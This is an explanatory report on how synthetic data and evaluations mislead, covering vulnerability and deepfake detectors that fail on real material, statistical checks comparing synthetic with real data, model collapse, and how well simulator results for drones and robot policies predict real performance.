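| Detector | Original training data | F1 reported by its developers | F1 on Chromium and Debian | F1 there after retraining on real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
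| VulDeePecker | partly artificial | 85.4% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| SySeVR | partly artificial | 85.2% | 10.4% | 30.3% |
| Russell and colleagues' network | artificial | 84.0% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Devign | real code from two other projects | 73.3% | 16.7% | 29.9% |

Chakraborty and colleagues also used a second set of real code, from the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Across both sets, F1 fell by an average of 73% when they used the detectors as originally trained, and by 54% when they retrained them on real code.

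VulDeePecker's precision on Chromium and Debian was 11.1% and its recall was 13.6%. In a project with 10,000 functions, 916 of them vulnerable, it would flag roughly 1,120 functions. About 125 of these would contain real flaws, and VulDeePecker would miss nearly 800 other vulnerable functions. A developer who picked 1,120 functions at random would find about 103 vulnerable ones. VulDeePecker's accuracy was 79%, lower than the roughly 91% a program would score by calling every function clean.

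Duplicates help explain the high original scores. Before training, VulDeePecker's software cut the code into short slices and replaced most names with standard ones such as VAR1 and FUNC1, so many different programs ended up identical. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 67% of the resulting samples were duplicates, as were 69% of those in the artificial collection behind Russell and colleagues' network. In the real projects, less than 1% of samples were duplicates before this processing, and at most about 26% were after it. If two-thirds of the test samples also appear in the training data, a detector that memorises those and gets 60% of the rest right will score 87%.

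The detectors also seemed to be learning shortcuts, which are features that accompany the right answer in a particular dataset but have no real connection to it. A system that relies on a shortcut fails on data where that pattern does not hold. Testing on held-back data from the same dataset does not expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too. To look for shortcuts, Chakraborty and colleagues used a tool that estimates how much each word or symbol in the code contributed to a prediction. In one function that Russell and colleagues' network had correctly flagged, the most influential code was near the beginning, but the flaw was in three later lines that write text into memory, so the network appears to have flagged the function for the wrong reason.

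Some flaws are also hard to detect from a single piece of code. In *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection*, Sejfia, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that these detectors assess one unit at a time, such as a line or a function. This works well when the unit contains the whole flaw, but if a flaw depends on two functions, a detector that examines only one of them lacks some of the evidence.

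Chakraborty and colleagues built their own detector, ReVeal, to show what a better design could achieve. It represents code as a graph of how data and control move through the program, and it balances the training data by adding synthetic vulnerable examples, made by blending the numerical descriptions of real ones. Synthetic data had been part of the problem, but this balancing improved the results. ReVeal's F1 of 41% on Chromium and Debian was the best in the comparison, but its precision was only 31%, meaning that about seven in ten of its alarms were false.

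VulDeePecker's developers described their design principles as preliminary and called for research into what such detectors can and cannot do. After several failed attempts to get Devign's code from its developers, Chakraborty and colleagues rebuilt the detector from its published description. Their version scored 57% on the FFmpeg and QEMU code, where the original had reported 73%, so the rebuilding may account for part of Devign's drop in performance.

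The simplest check would have been to remove the duplicates and test the detector on a project that supplied none of its training data, with flaws as rare as they are in practice. Another quick test is to run the detector on a function before and after the flaw is patched. If it flags both versions, it has probably not recognised the flaw.

These 2020 results are dated, but *Deep Learning Aided Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a survey of seven years of research, still found significant challenges at every stage of building such detectors. These detectors are small networks trained for a single task. The strongest general-purpose language models of 2026 can read many files together and run the code, and they find and exploit flaws in real software, so the 2020 figures don't show the limits of these newer models.

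### Deepfake detectors

A deepfake is a video, recording or image generated or altered with AI. Researchers train detectors on collections of real and fake material, and usually make the fakes themselves by applying a handful of techniques to selected real recordings. This gives them hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, but the videos tend to follow a few set formats, the audio is often entirely in English, and the techniques become outdated.

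Detectors score very well on these collections. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AASIST, an audio detector, has an AUC of 1.00 to two decimal places on its original test data.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested such detectors on material that people had come across in 2024. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists and fact-checkers, and later the general public, could submit suspicious media. The team added posts from the social network X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. After removing duplicates, and images and videos without realistic faces, they had 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

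Seven people labelled the material by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checking organisations and looking for signs of AI, such as lips that do not quite match the words. They left out anything they could not classify. When the head of the team rechecked a sample, the labels differed for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio files and 9% of images, mostly because one person had chosen "unknown".

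The collection is harder to classify than an average social media feed, because people seldom submit videos that are obviously real or obviously fake. The results therefore apply best to videos sent to fact-checkers. A company that scans every upload would see a different mix.

The team tested three freely available detectors for each type of media. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores:

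| Media | Average AUC on original test data | Average AUC on 2024 material | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% |

Chandra and colleagues report a 50% fall for video, but the fall calculated from their individual scores is 41%. Either fall is worse than it sounds, because a detector is already useless at an AUC of 0.5, half the perfect score of 1.

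This did not show in some of the other measures. UFD, an image detector, caught 99.9% of the fakes and had an F1 of 77%, the highest of the three image detectors. But it labelled nearly every image fake, including 99% of the real ones, which made it worthless as a detector. Its F1 was still good because 61% of the images in the collection were fake.

Commercial detectors did better. The team tested 22 models from seven companies, none of which had seen the test material. The best video model was right 78% of the time and the best audio model 89%. For the best image model, the published tables give both 82% and 86%. The contracts required the team to keep the companies anonymous, so buyers cannot use these results to choose a supplier. The choice matters, because the second- and third-best video models were right only 66% and 59% of the time. The audio result probably overstates accuracy,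 because when other evidence was inconclusive, the team labelled a recording fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed and it contained audible signs of faking.

The team estimates that trained analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, and none of the commercial models reached that level. But the estimate is based on how often the labellers agreed with each other, and people who use the same methods can agree on a wrong answer.

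Retraining the free detectors on 60% of the new material also improved their accuracy on the rest. The best video detector's accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, and the best audio detector reached 86%, so both came close to the best commercial models. Image detectors improved much less, probably because there were too few images to learn from. The training and test files came from the same year and much the same sources, so these gains do not show how the retrained detectors would handle later fakes.

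Some of the developers reported that their own systems had failed. Jongwook Choi, who helped create the video detector Styleflow, co-wrote *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, as did three of the four people behind the image detector DistilDIRE. Styleflow's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.51, and DistilDIRE's from 0.99 to 0.52. The team also warns that its collection will soon be outdated. It plans to lift most access restrictions in May 2027, when it expects generative AI to have moved far beyond these examples. The scores describe detectors available in 2024, so a buyer today should ask for newer scores.

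A small sample of recent material would have exposed the problem. Out of 30 files, a detector that is right 95% of the time should classify 28 or 29 correctly, while one that is right 60% of the time will average 18. A few dozen files are usually enough to reveal a drop this large, provided they are newer than the training data and come from the people who will use the detector.

### Proved and inferred causes

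The suspected cause of Watson's failure is that invented cases carry the preferences of the people who write them. If one or two doctors decide what treatment every imaginary patient with ovarian cancer should receive, the system will probably learn their habits. In slides, Norden blamed the training for advice that departed from American national guidelines. Wu and colleagues' review offers some independent support. In a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, when doctors explained why their choices differed from Watson's, a third of the time they said its advice did not follow those guidelines.

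That is still an inference, because neither the slides nor the concordance studies compare Watson with a version trained on real patients. Training on real MSK records might have led to similar recommendations, since doctors at the same hospital also chose the treatments in those records.

For the vulnerability detectors, Chakraborty and colleagues measured both the duplicates and the fall in performance. They did not rerun the original tests without duplicates, so we don't know how much the duplicates inflated the scores. The evidence for shortcuts is weaker because it relies on a few examples and on a tool that only approximates what a network is doing. A more direct test would be to change the suspected shortcut, for example by renaming a function, while leaving the flaw in place, and see whether the prediction changes. Artificial code can't be the whole explanation for the fall in performance,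 because Devign learned from real code and also did badly on Chromium and Debian.

The evidence is strongest where the system did not adapt to changes in the real world. In South Korea, Watson's agreement with doctors on metastatic colorectal cancer was 64.2% before the health system began to pay for newer biological drugs. It fell to 20.3% afterwards, because doctors switched to the new drugs while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy.

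The deepfake study comes close to an experiment on the same question. Two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on other videos. After the team retrained the detectors on data that included such videos, the gap shrank to 5.4%. Most of the original gap therefore came from the detectors' lack of training on such videos.

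Before retraining, the detectors were 17.4% less accurate on videos in which someone had altered an object, a place or a body instead of a face. After retraining, that gap had grown to 35.5%. Chandra and colleagues think the likely cause is that most of the detectors are designed to look for fakery in the face. Newer training data alone is unlikely to help such a detector spot a changed background.

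## Comparing synthetic data with real data, and correcting it

Developers can compare a synthetic dataset with real data before they train a model. Even a count of duplicates would have given VulDeePecker's developers an early warning. More thorough comparisons start with single variables, then move to combinations of variables, and then to rare cases.

### Single variables, combinations and rare cases

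The first step is to compare each variable's average, spread and range in the synthetic and real data. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) also starts with summary statistics in its sequence of checks for patient records, which ends with clinical consistency. It also recommends plotting the data, because datasets with the same averages and correlations can have very different shapes.

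Simple checks catch serious faults. *Beyond Fidelity* (2026) compares patients' head CT scans with two synthetic sets from the XCIST simulator. The synthetic scans covered only a small part of the variation in brightness among the real ones.

The second step is to look at variables together. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are over 70, half take a certain drug, and 40% are both. A generator that treats age and the drug as independent will produce 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% who are both:

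| Patients | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70, taking the drug | 40% | 25% |
| Over 70, not taking it | 10% | 25% |
| 70 or under, taking it | 10% | 25% |
| 70 or under, not taking it | 40% | 25% |

The synthetic data passes every check on an individual variable, because in both datasets half the patients are over 70 and half take the drug. But 80% of the patients over 70 take the drug in the real data, compared with 50% in the synthetic data. A hospital that used the synthetic data to plan kidney tests for patients over 70 on the drug would expect to test 2,500 of every 10,000 patients instead of 4,000.

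A table of correlations would reveal this fault (0.6 in the real data, zero in the synthetic), but checking pairs isn't always enough either. For example, real patients might always have either none or exactly two of three yes-or-no features, with all four possibilities equally common. Each feature then occurs in half the patients and each pair in a quarter, exactly as if the features were independent. A generator that assumes independence will pass every pairwise check and still give 12.5% of its patients all three features, a combination that never occurs in real patients.

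Images have joint behaviour too. For example, the two views of each breast in a standard mammogram have to be consistent with each other. *Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) describes a generator that produces both views at once. A non-expert looked at 500 synthetic pairs and judged 94% of them consistent. The researchers then measured how far the breast outlines overlapped in the two views and found statistically significant differences from 2,500 real pairs. The paper's text and table give very different p-values, but the size of the difference matters more here, and the averages differed by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With enough images, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a developer should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter for the task.

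The third comparison is a count of rare cases, which covers only the cases someone has thought to list by name. If a condition affects 0.5% of real patients, 2,000 synthetic records should include about ten people with it. A faithful generator would omit the condition from a set this size less than once in 20,000 tries, so a count of zero is strong evidence that the generator is not reproducing it properly.

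### Training a model to tell real from synthetic

A classifier two-sample test replaces the separate checks with a single check of whether a model can learn to tell the two datasets apart. The tester mixes equal numbers of real and synthetic records, labels each with its origin, and trains a classifier on part of the mixture. The classifier then predicts the origin of the remaining records. If the datasets come from the same distribution, it will be right about half the time.

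With n test records, chance alone moves the accuracy around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n, as David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab explain in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2017). At the usual 5% significance level, the test detects a difference if

accuracy > 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n

The threshold is 54.1% for 400 test records and 50.8% for 10,000, so an accuracy of 53% would count as a difference only in the larger test.

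An accuracy near 50% means this classifier, with this much data, found no difference. In the hospital example, the best possible rule is to guess "real" for older patients on the drug and younger patients off it, and "synthetic" for everyone else. This rule is right 65% of the time. A tester who ran only a basic logistic regression would pass the faulty generator, because the regression adds up a separate contribution from each variable. Neither variable is informative alone, so the regression's accuracy would stay at 50%.

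The choice of judge makes a similar difference with images. *Alarming New Study* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that four language models that accept images were between 52% and 89% accurate at telling real chest X-rays from ones made by a generator called RoentGen. Someone who had used only the weakest model might have concluded that RoentGen's images were indistinguishable from real ones. Expert judgement varies too. Radiologists scored between 62% and 78% in that study, while in another experiment, *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), sixteen radiologists identified 96.6% of the generated images as fake.

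This test barely detects errors in rare cases. If a generator leaves out a group that makes up 0.5% of real patients and gets everything else right, the best possible classifier would be correct only 50.25% of the time. The test would need more than 100,000 records for that accuracy to exceed the threshold, whereas counting found the same fault with 2,000.

High classifier accuracy can also mislead. The classifier may have relied on a trivial difference, such as synthetic patients' weights all being whole numbers. Tobin and colleagues' images of checkered tables were useful for training, even though any classifier could have told them from photographs. A tester should therefore check which features the classifier relied on and whether they matter for the task.

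A generator that only copies its training records will look perfect when compared with them, but it adds no new information and exposes private data. Evaluators can help detect copying by comparing the synthetic records with held-out real ones and by measuring how close each synthetic record is to its nearest neighbour in the training set.

A single similarity score is a poor basis for accepting synthetic medical images. *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (2024), which covers a competition to generate medical images, warns that a number describing a whole collection may not meaningfully describe individual images. It advises testing each image on many statistics chosen for their relevance to the medical field.

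### Comparing shapes

Some of the newer statistics compare shape using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies features, such as connected pieces and holes, that survive when an object stretches or bends. For a greyscale image, a program can start with only the darkest pixels and gradually add brighter ones. Dark patches appear and merge, and rings form and fill in. A list called a persistence diagram records the brightness at which each feature appears and disappears. Two images with the same overall mix of light and dark can have quite different diagrams.

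*Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (Robinson and Turner, 2013) proposed a way to compare two groups of diagrams. The tester calculates how much the diagrams differ within each group, then shuffles the group labels many times and repeats the calculation each time. If the real and synthetic images have different structure, the original groups will be more uniform than nearly all the shuffled ones. *Beyond the Lower-Star Filtration* (2026) points out two weaknesses: the statistic does not directly measure the distance between the groups, and the calculation can be slow on large datasets.

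Yulia Gel, a statistician at Virginia Tech, and colleagues at three other universities published a method in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 that also combines topology with statistics. It is meant to show whether synthetic images could replace patient data in clinical trials of new scanners. The team tested it by comparing synthetic mammograms with real patient data across different radiation doses, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), which carries the university's announcement. The researchers say the method let them assess how faithfully the synthetic images replaced the human data. They have also applied it to synthetic versions of wood, fabric and metal, and are talking to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about adapting it for device reviews.

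Gel wants trials with synthetic data to "reach the same conclusions we would get with real people", which is a demanding standard. Structural resemblance is evidence that a trial would meet it, but not proof, because a generator could reproduce the texture of breast tissue and still draw tumours that are too easy to see. The announcement gives no sample sizes or error rates. A regulator would want to know how often the method wrongly reports a difference between two batches of real mammograms, and how small a fault it reliably detects.

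*Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data Generated To Augment Small Sample Datasets* (2022) found that common measures, including one based on a classifier's predictions, often suggested that synthetic and real data were similar when their topology was fundamentally different. This is a reason to use topology alongside other tests on small tables of data. But the topological score calls for caution, because it varied widely from run to run and sometimes exceeded its theoretical maximum.

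### Train on synthetic, test on real

A more practical test is to train the intended system on synthetic data and measure its performance on held-out real cases. The result means little without a baseline, so the tester trains the same system on real data and uses the same test cases. The numbers below are invented:

| Training data | Accuracy on real patients | Accuracy on real patients over 80 |
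|---|---|---|
| 10,000 synthetic records | 81% | 58% |
| 2,000 real records | 84% | 71% |
| 2,000 real and 10,000 synthetic | 87% | 70% |
| 10,000 real records | 88% | 76% |

Training on synthetic records alone gave an accuracy of 81%, which was lower than training on a fifth as many real records. The synthetic records seem to be useful as an addition to real ones, since the mixture came within a percentage point of the accuracy achieved with 10,000 real records. They did not improve accuracy for patients over 80, which suggests that the generator represents this group badly.

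The size of the test set limits these conclusions. With 1,000 test patients, each overall figure is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. If only 50 of them are over 80, the figures in the last column are uncertain by about 13 points, so the tester would need more patients of that age before blaming the generator.

Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) found a similar pattern in medical imaging when they reviewed 160 studies for *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*. When systems learned to outline organs or tumours from synthetic images alone, the median drop in the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, was 10.2%. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised the score by a median of 1.2% and classification accuracy by 4.3%. The reviewers judged only 38% of the studies to have a low risk of bias, so even these modest gains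 may be overstated.

Similarity scores are a weak substitute for this test. *The Beauty or the Beast* (2023) found on two public medical datasets that images with high fidelity scores did not reliably help a system learn. According to OC Academy's blog post *synthetic radiomics data validation flaws*, a 2026 study of 50 public datasets by García-Hidalgo and colleagues found that better quality scores went with better performance across different generators, but not among datasets from a single generator. A developer tuning one generator could therefore raise its score without improving the system trained on its data.

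Training on synthetic data and testing on real data also has limits. The result applies to one task and one kind of model, so data that train a good tumour detector may be useless for predicting survival. If the real test cases come from the hospital that supplied the generator's training data, the test cannot show how the system will perform in another hospital. The method also requires real cases. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* offers developers simulated breast images for training and comparing algorithms, but states that they cannot fully replace real patient data for evaluation.

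### Model collapse

The loss of rare cases gets worse when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain condition, and a simple generator learns the proportions from 100 patient records. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 patients has the condition, in which case the generator gives it a probability of zero and no later generation can bring it back. If each new generator learns from 100 records produced by the last, the condition has about a 73% chance of vanishing within five generations. A condition that affects half the patients has almost no chance of vanishing in that time.

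Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this process model collapse and demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, each time on text written by the previous version. The model first lost information about rare events, which form the tails of the distribution. Later versions drifted further from the original text. In one example, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original human text in each round.

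That last result suggests a reply, which Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues developed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They argued that developers do not usually throw away the old data each time a model produces more. In a simple linear model, if c is the error after one generation, the error after n generations is

- replacing the data each time: c × n
- keeping all earlier data and adding to it: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

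After ten generations, the first error is 10c and the second is about 1.55c. The second never exceeds about 1.64c, however many generations follow. Experiments with language models, molecules and pictures of faces were consistent with this pattern.

The two results are compatible because they describe different practices. The reassuring result depends on the developer keeping the real data and letting the training set grow. If the training set stays the same size while the pool of generated text expands, real text makes up a shrinking share of the training set. Old data also can't cover anything that happened after they were collected. The practical precaution is to keep a labelled store of real records and recount the listed rare cases after every round of generation.

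### Repairing a dataset or a simulator

After a comparison reveals a fault, a developer can sometimes correct the data directly. In the hospital example, the developer can weight each synthetic record by its group's share of the real data divided by that group's share of the synthetic data. Older patients on the drug and younger patients off it get a weight of 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, and everyone else gets 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The weighted data then have the right proportions, but estimates from them are less precise, because 10,000 records weighted this way carry about as much information as 7,350 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't correct for a group missing from the synthetic data, because there are no records to weight.

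*Fitting the topology of synthetic particle systems with a novel graph representation* (Memmesheimer, 2026) describes a way to adjust synthetic images of particles after a generator has made them. The adjustment brings the images closer to real ones in topology and geometry without changing the distribution of particle sizes. Keeping that distribution the same is important because a correction that fixes one property can easily spoil another.

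When the data comes from a simulator, developers can measure the simulator's errors against real-world behaviour and add them to the simulation. The best-known success with this method is Swift, a racing drone described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023).

Drone racers fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates, steering by video from an onboard camera. The Swift system did this without a human pilot. It estimated its position and speed from a camera and motion sensors, and a small neural network turned those estimates into flight commands. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator, taking 100 million steps in about 50 minutes on a single workstation.

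The simulator was wrong in two ways that mattered at racing speed. It did not reproduce the errors in the drone's position estimates, which drift when the camera image blurs or no gate is in view. It also miscalculated some of the forces on the drone, because airflow around four propellers at high speed is very hard to calculate.

To measure these errors, the team flew the real drone in a space fitted with motion-capture cameras, which recorded its true position. The difference between the true position and the drone's own estimate gave the sensing error at each moment. The difference between the real and simulated acceleration gave the error in the forces.

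The team modelled the two errors differently. Sensing errors vary between flights even on the same path, so the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can generate many plausible error patterns instead of a single average. The errors in the forces were more repeatable, so the simulator looked up the most similar moments in the recorded flights and added their average error to its calculation. The network then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

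Swift raced three human champions on an indoor course with seven gates and a 75-metre lap. The first to complete three laps won. The pilots had a week to practise on the course.

| Opponent | Title | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 2019 MultiGP World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

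Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. The exact 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 39% to 79%, so the races show that it competed at the champions' level but don't establish whether it was better than them. Swift lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two by being slower.

Swift and the human pilots each had advantages in the contest. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with roughly 220 for an expert pilot, and it could read its motion sensors directly. The humans had a camera that refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

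Kaufmann and colleagues described conditions that Swift could not handle. Its vision system relied on the surroundings looking as they had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Human pilots could keep racing after a crash if their drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash. The races took place indoors, without wind, and the team had measured the simulator's errors on the same course. A new course or a modified aircraft would need new measurements.

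Autonomous drones have since raced human pilots outside the laboratory. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won an international competition in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones, then beat human pilots, including three former Drone Racing League champions, in a knockout tournament. It used one forward-facing camera and reached nearly 96 kilometres an hour. Its neural network sent commands straight to the motors, whereas Swift's went through a conventional controller. The Delft result is separate evidence that training in simulation can transfer to racing at this level, though the drone still raced on a prepared course.

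### Tuning to the real test set

Developers can use real test data to correct synthetic data, but each correction makes the same test less trustworthy. *Closing the Sim2Real Gap with NVIDIA Isaac Sim and NVIDIA Isaac Replicator*, an undated article by the chip company NVIDIA, describes a project that shows both effects. The technology company Trimble wanted to use Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, inside buildings, so Spot needed to recognise doors. NVIDIA's team trained a standard object detector entirely on synthetic images and tested it on about 1,000 real ones. They scored it by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the doors with fewer false alarms.

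| Synthetic scene | Training images | Average precision on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Furnished rooms, doors at random angles, one fixed door texture | 500 | 5% |
| 30 wood-like door textures, varied lighting, door handles and frames added | 500 | 57% |
| Varied walls, floors and ceilings, plus potted plants, carts and corridor views | 4,000 | about 87% |

The detector did very poorly in its first test on real images, which showed that it was not ready for use, and its errors showed the team what to fix. It had learned the texture of one simulated door. After the team varied the texture, the detector still mistook potted plants and QR codes for doors, so they added plants and patterned walls to the scene. Throughout, they changed only the data and left the detector's settings alone. The last step also used eight times as many images, so the extra variety may not account for all of the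 final 30-point gain.

But the team had seen the detector's mistakes on those 1,000 images before making the changes, so the images had become part of the tuning. The article mentions no second set of real images for a final test. The 87%, NVIDIA's own figure, is therefore probably higher than the detector would score in a building the team had not studied.

Part of this bias comes from picking the best result. If a team tests 20 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 1,000 independent images per version, the best will score about 82.4% by luck. That effect is far too small to explain a rise from 5% to 87%, so the detector clearly improved. A bigger concern is that the team may have fitted the scene to particular buildings. Adding potted plants helps at sites that have them, but another site might have lift doors, tall cupboards or plastic sheeting over the doorways.

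The remedy is to divide the real images by building before the work starts, because two photographs of the same corridor test nearly the same thing. The team can study its mistakes on images from some buildings as often as it likes and leave images from the others unused until the design is final. Trimble planned to use Spot on construction sites as well as in finished interiors, so photographs from an unfamiliar construction site would have made a good final test.

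## Measuring how well simulated results predict real ones

Developers who have corrected a simulator usually want to use it to test systems as well as train them. Real robot tests are slow because someone has to reset the scene and record the outcome after every attempt. Before relying on simulated results, developers can measure how well those results predict real ones.

### Paired trials

In a paired trial, the same system attempts the same case once in simulation and once in reality. The tester draws a random sample of the real conditions the system will face, such as a parcel, its position on the belt and the lighting, and rebuilds each one in the simulator. The tester then runs the system in both places and subtracts the simulated result from the real one. It is important to start from real conditions because a tester who started from simulated scenes, and recreated the convenient ones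 in reality, would miss whatever the simulator cannot represent.

Suppose a robot attempts 60 parcels in both settings (the numbers are invented):

| | Succeeds in simulation | Fails in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in reality | 35 | 1 |
| Fails in reality | 10 | 14 |

The robot succeeded with 36 parcels in reality (60%) and 45 in simulation (75%), so the simulator overestimated the robot's success rate by 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this overestimate is about 5 to 25 points.

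If the tester had used 60 parcels in reality and a different 60 in simulation, the same success rates would have given a margin of about 17 points either way, too wide to rule out a gap of zero. Pairing narrows the margin because a parcel that is difficult in reality tends to be difficult in simulation too, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty.

### Correlation and rank violation

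A developer choosing between several policies may only need the simulator to put them in the right order. If Rᵢ is the real score of policy i, Sᵢ is its simulated score, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages, Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √( Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² )

Pearson correlation equals 1 when the policies' simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. It equals 1 whenever the simulator ranks all the policies in the correct order.

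Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), unlike the previous two measures, directly shows how much real performance would be lost by choosing the wrong policy. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and notes the largest gap in real performance among those pairs. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies, so lower is better.

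| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Largest real gap among wrongly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |

The simulator wrongly ranks B above A and gets the other two pairs right, so MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.067. Pearson correlation is 0.81 and rank correlation is 0.5. If B's real score were 0.35, rank correlation would stay at 0.5, but MMRV would rise to 0.233 because B's real score would be 0.35 below A's instead of 0.10.

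A simulator can score perfectly on all three measures and still give the wrong success rate for every policy. If its success rates are all 20 percentage points too high, A, B and C score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, both correlations are 1, and MMRV is zero. A buyer who requires 85% success and trusts the simulator would then accept policy A, which actually succeeds 70% of the time.

### Robot simulators compared with real robots

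Kadian and colleagues asked in 2020 whether tests in simulation predict how real robots perform. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), early work of this kind showed that developers need paired measurements from simulation and the real world to establish a simulator's usefulness, and cannot infer it from realistic graphics. SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes released in 2024, applied the same approach to robots that handle objects. Later studies adopted the SIMPLER paper's mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) metric.

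The 2026 study tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, on one type of real robot and in three simulators. All five were vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers varied the appearance of the scene, the layout of the objects and the wording of the instructions, and also tried unfamiliar objects. They ran 1,115 real attempts and 11,800 simulated ones.

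| Simulator | Average Pearson correlation | Average rank correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

The averages hide large differences. VLA-Arena reproduced the real order of the five policies exactly when the wording of the instruction changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the appearance of the scene changed. SIMPLER's averages cover fewer tests, because it has no setting for unfamiliar objects and the researchers left out two of the tasks.

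Some of the disagreement may come from chance variation in the real tests. With five real attempts per policy, task and type of change, each real success rate is based on about 45 attempts, which gives a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points either way. Two policies that are ten points apart could easily rank in the opposite order if someone repeated the experiment.

The researchers also checked whether the same changes hurt performance in simulation and on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts, and REALM reproduced that order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance most, so a developer relying on it might have worked on the wrong problem.

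Training the policies briefly on demonstrations from REALM before testing them there raised the average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated results were a less accurate guide to which changes reduced performance most than with no extra training. The researchers judged each number of demonstrations by how well the simulated results matched real ones, so a developer who chooses the number this way needs new real trials to confirm the improvement.

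Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, report much higher correlations. Their software builds a simulated scene from one video of a real scene. They tested five policies on four easier tasks and three policies on three harder ones, and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an average MMRV of 0.018. Yet the simulated success rates on the harder tasks were much too low:

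| Task | Real success of the three policies | Simulated success | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | 100%, 100%, 40% | 34%, 64%, 0% | 0.883 | 0 |
| Storing a marker in a drawer | 48%, 60%, 32% | 4%, 20%, 0% | 0.915 | 0 |
| Throwing away rubbish | 20%, 48%, 0% | 0%, 4%, 0% | 0.910 | 0.067 |

On an easier task, putting a marker in a cup, every simulated success rate was within eight percentage points of the real one, and the correlation was 0.995. The correlation for the drawer task was only slightly lower, at 0.915, even though the simulated success rates were 32 to 44 percentage points too low.

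Ranawaka and colleagues also started the simulated robot partway through the harder tasks, which raised the average correlation on those tasks from 0.902 to 0.951. For the drawer task, the simulated success rates rose to 52%, 76% and 36%, much closer to the real ones. But this doesn't mean the simulation had become more accurate, because the simulated robot now began with the drawer open, while the real robot still had to open it.

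In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated rooms from panoramic photographs. They tested four policies on three tasks, with 100 simulated and 20 real attempts in each configuration, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real results. To calculate it, they pooled four levels of difficulty, from familiar scenes and objects to unfamiliar ones. Pooling can produce a high correlation even when a simulator ranks policies badly. Suppose two policies score 0.80 and 0.70 in reality under easy conditions, and 0.30 and 0.20 under hard ones. A simulator that swaps the two scores at each level ranks the policies wrongly both times, but its pooled correlation is 0.92 because it still gives both policies lower scores under hard conditions. Lu and colleagues do report that their simulator preserved the policy rankings, which is more useful for choosing between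 policies.

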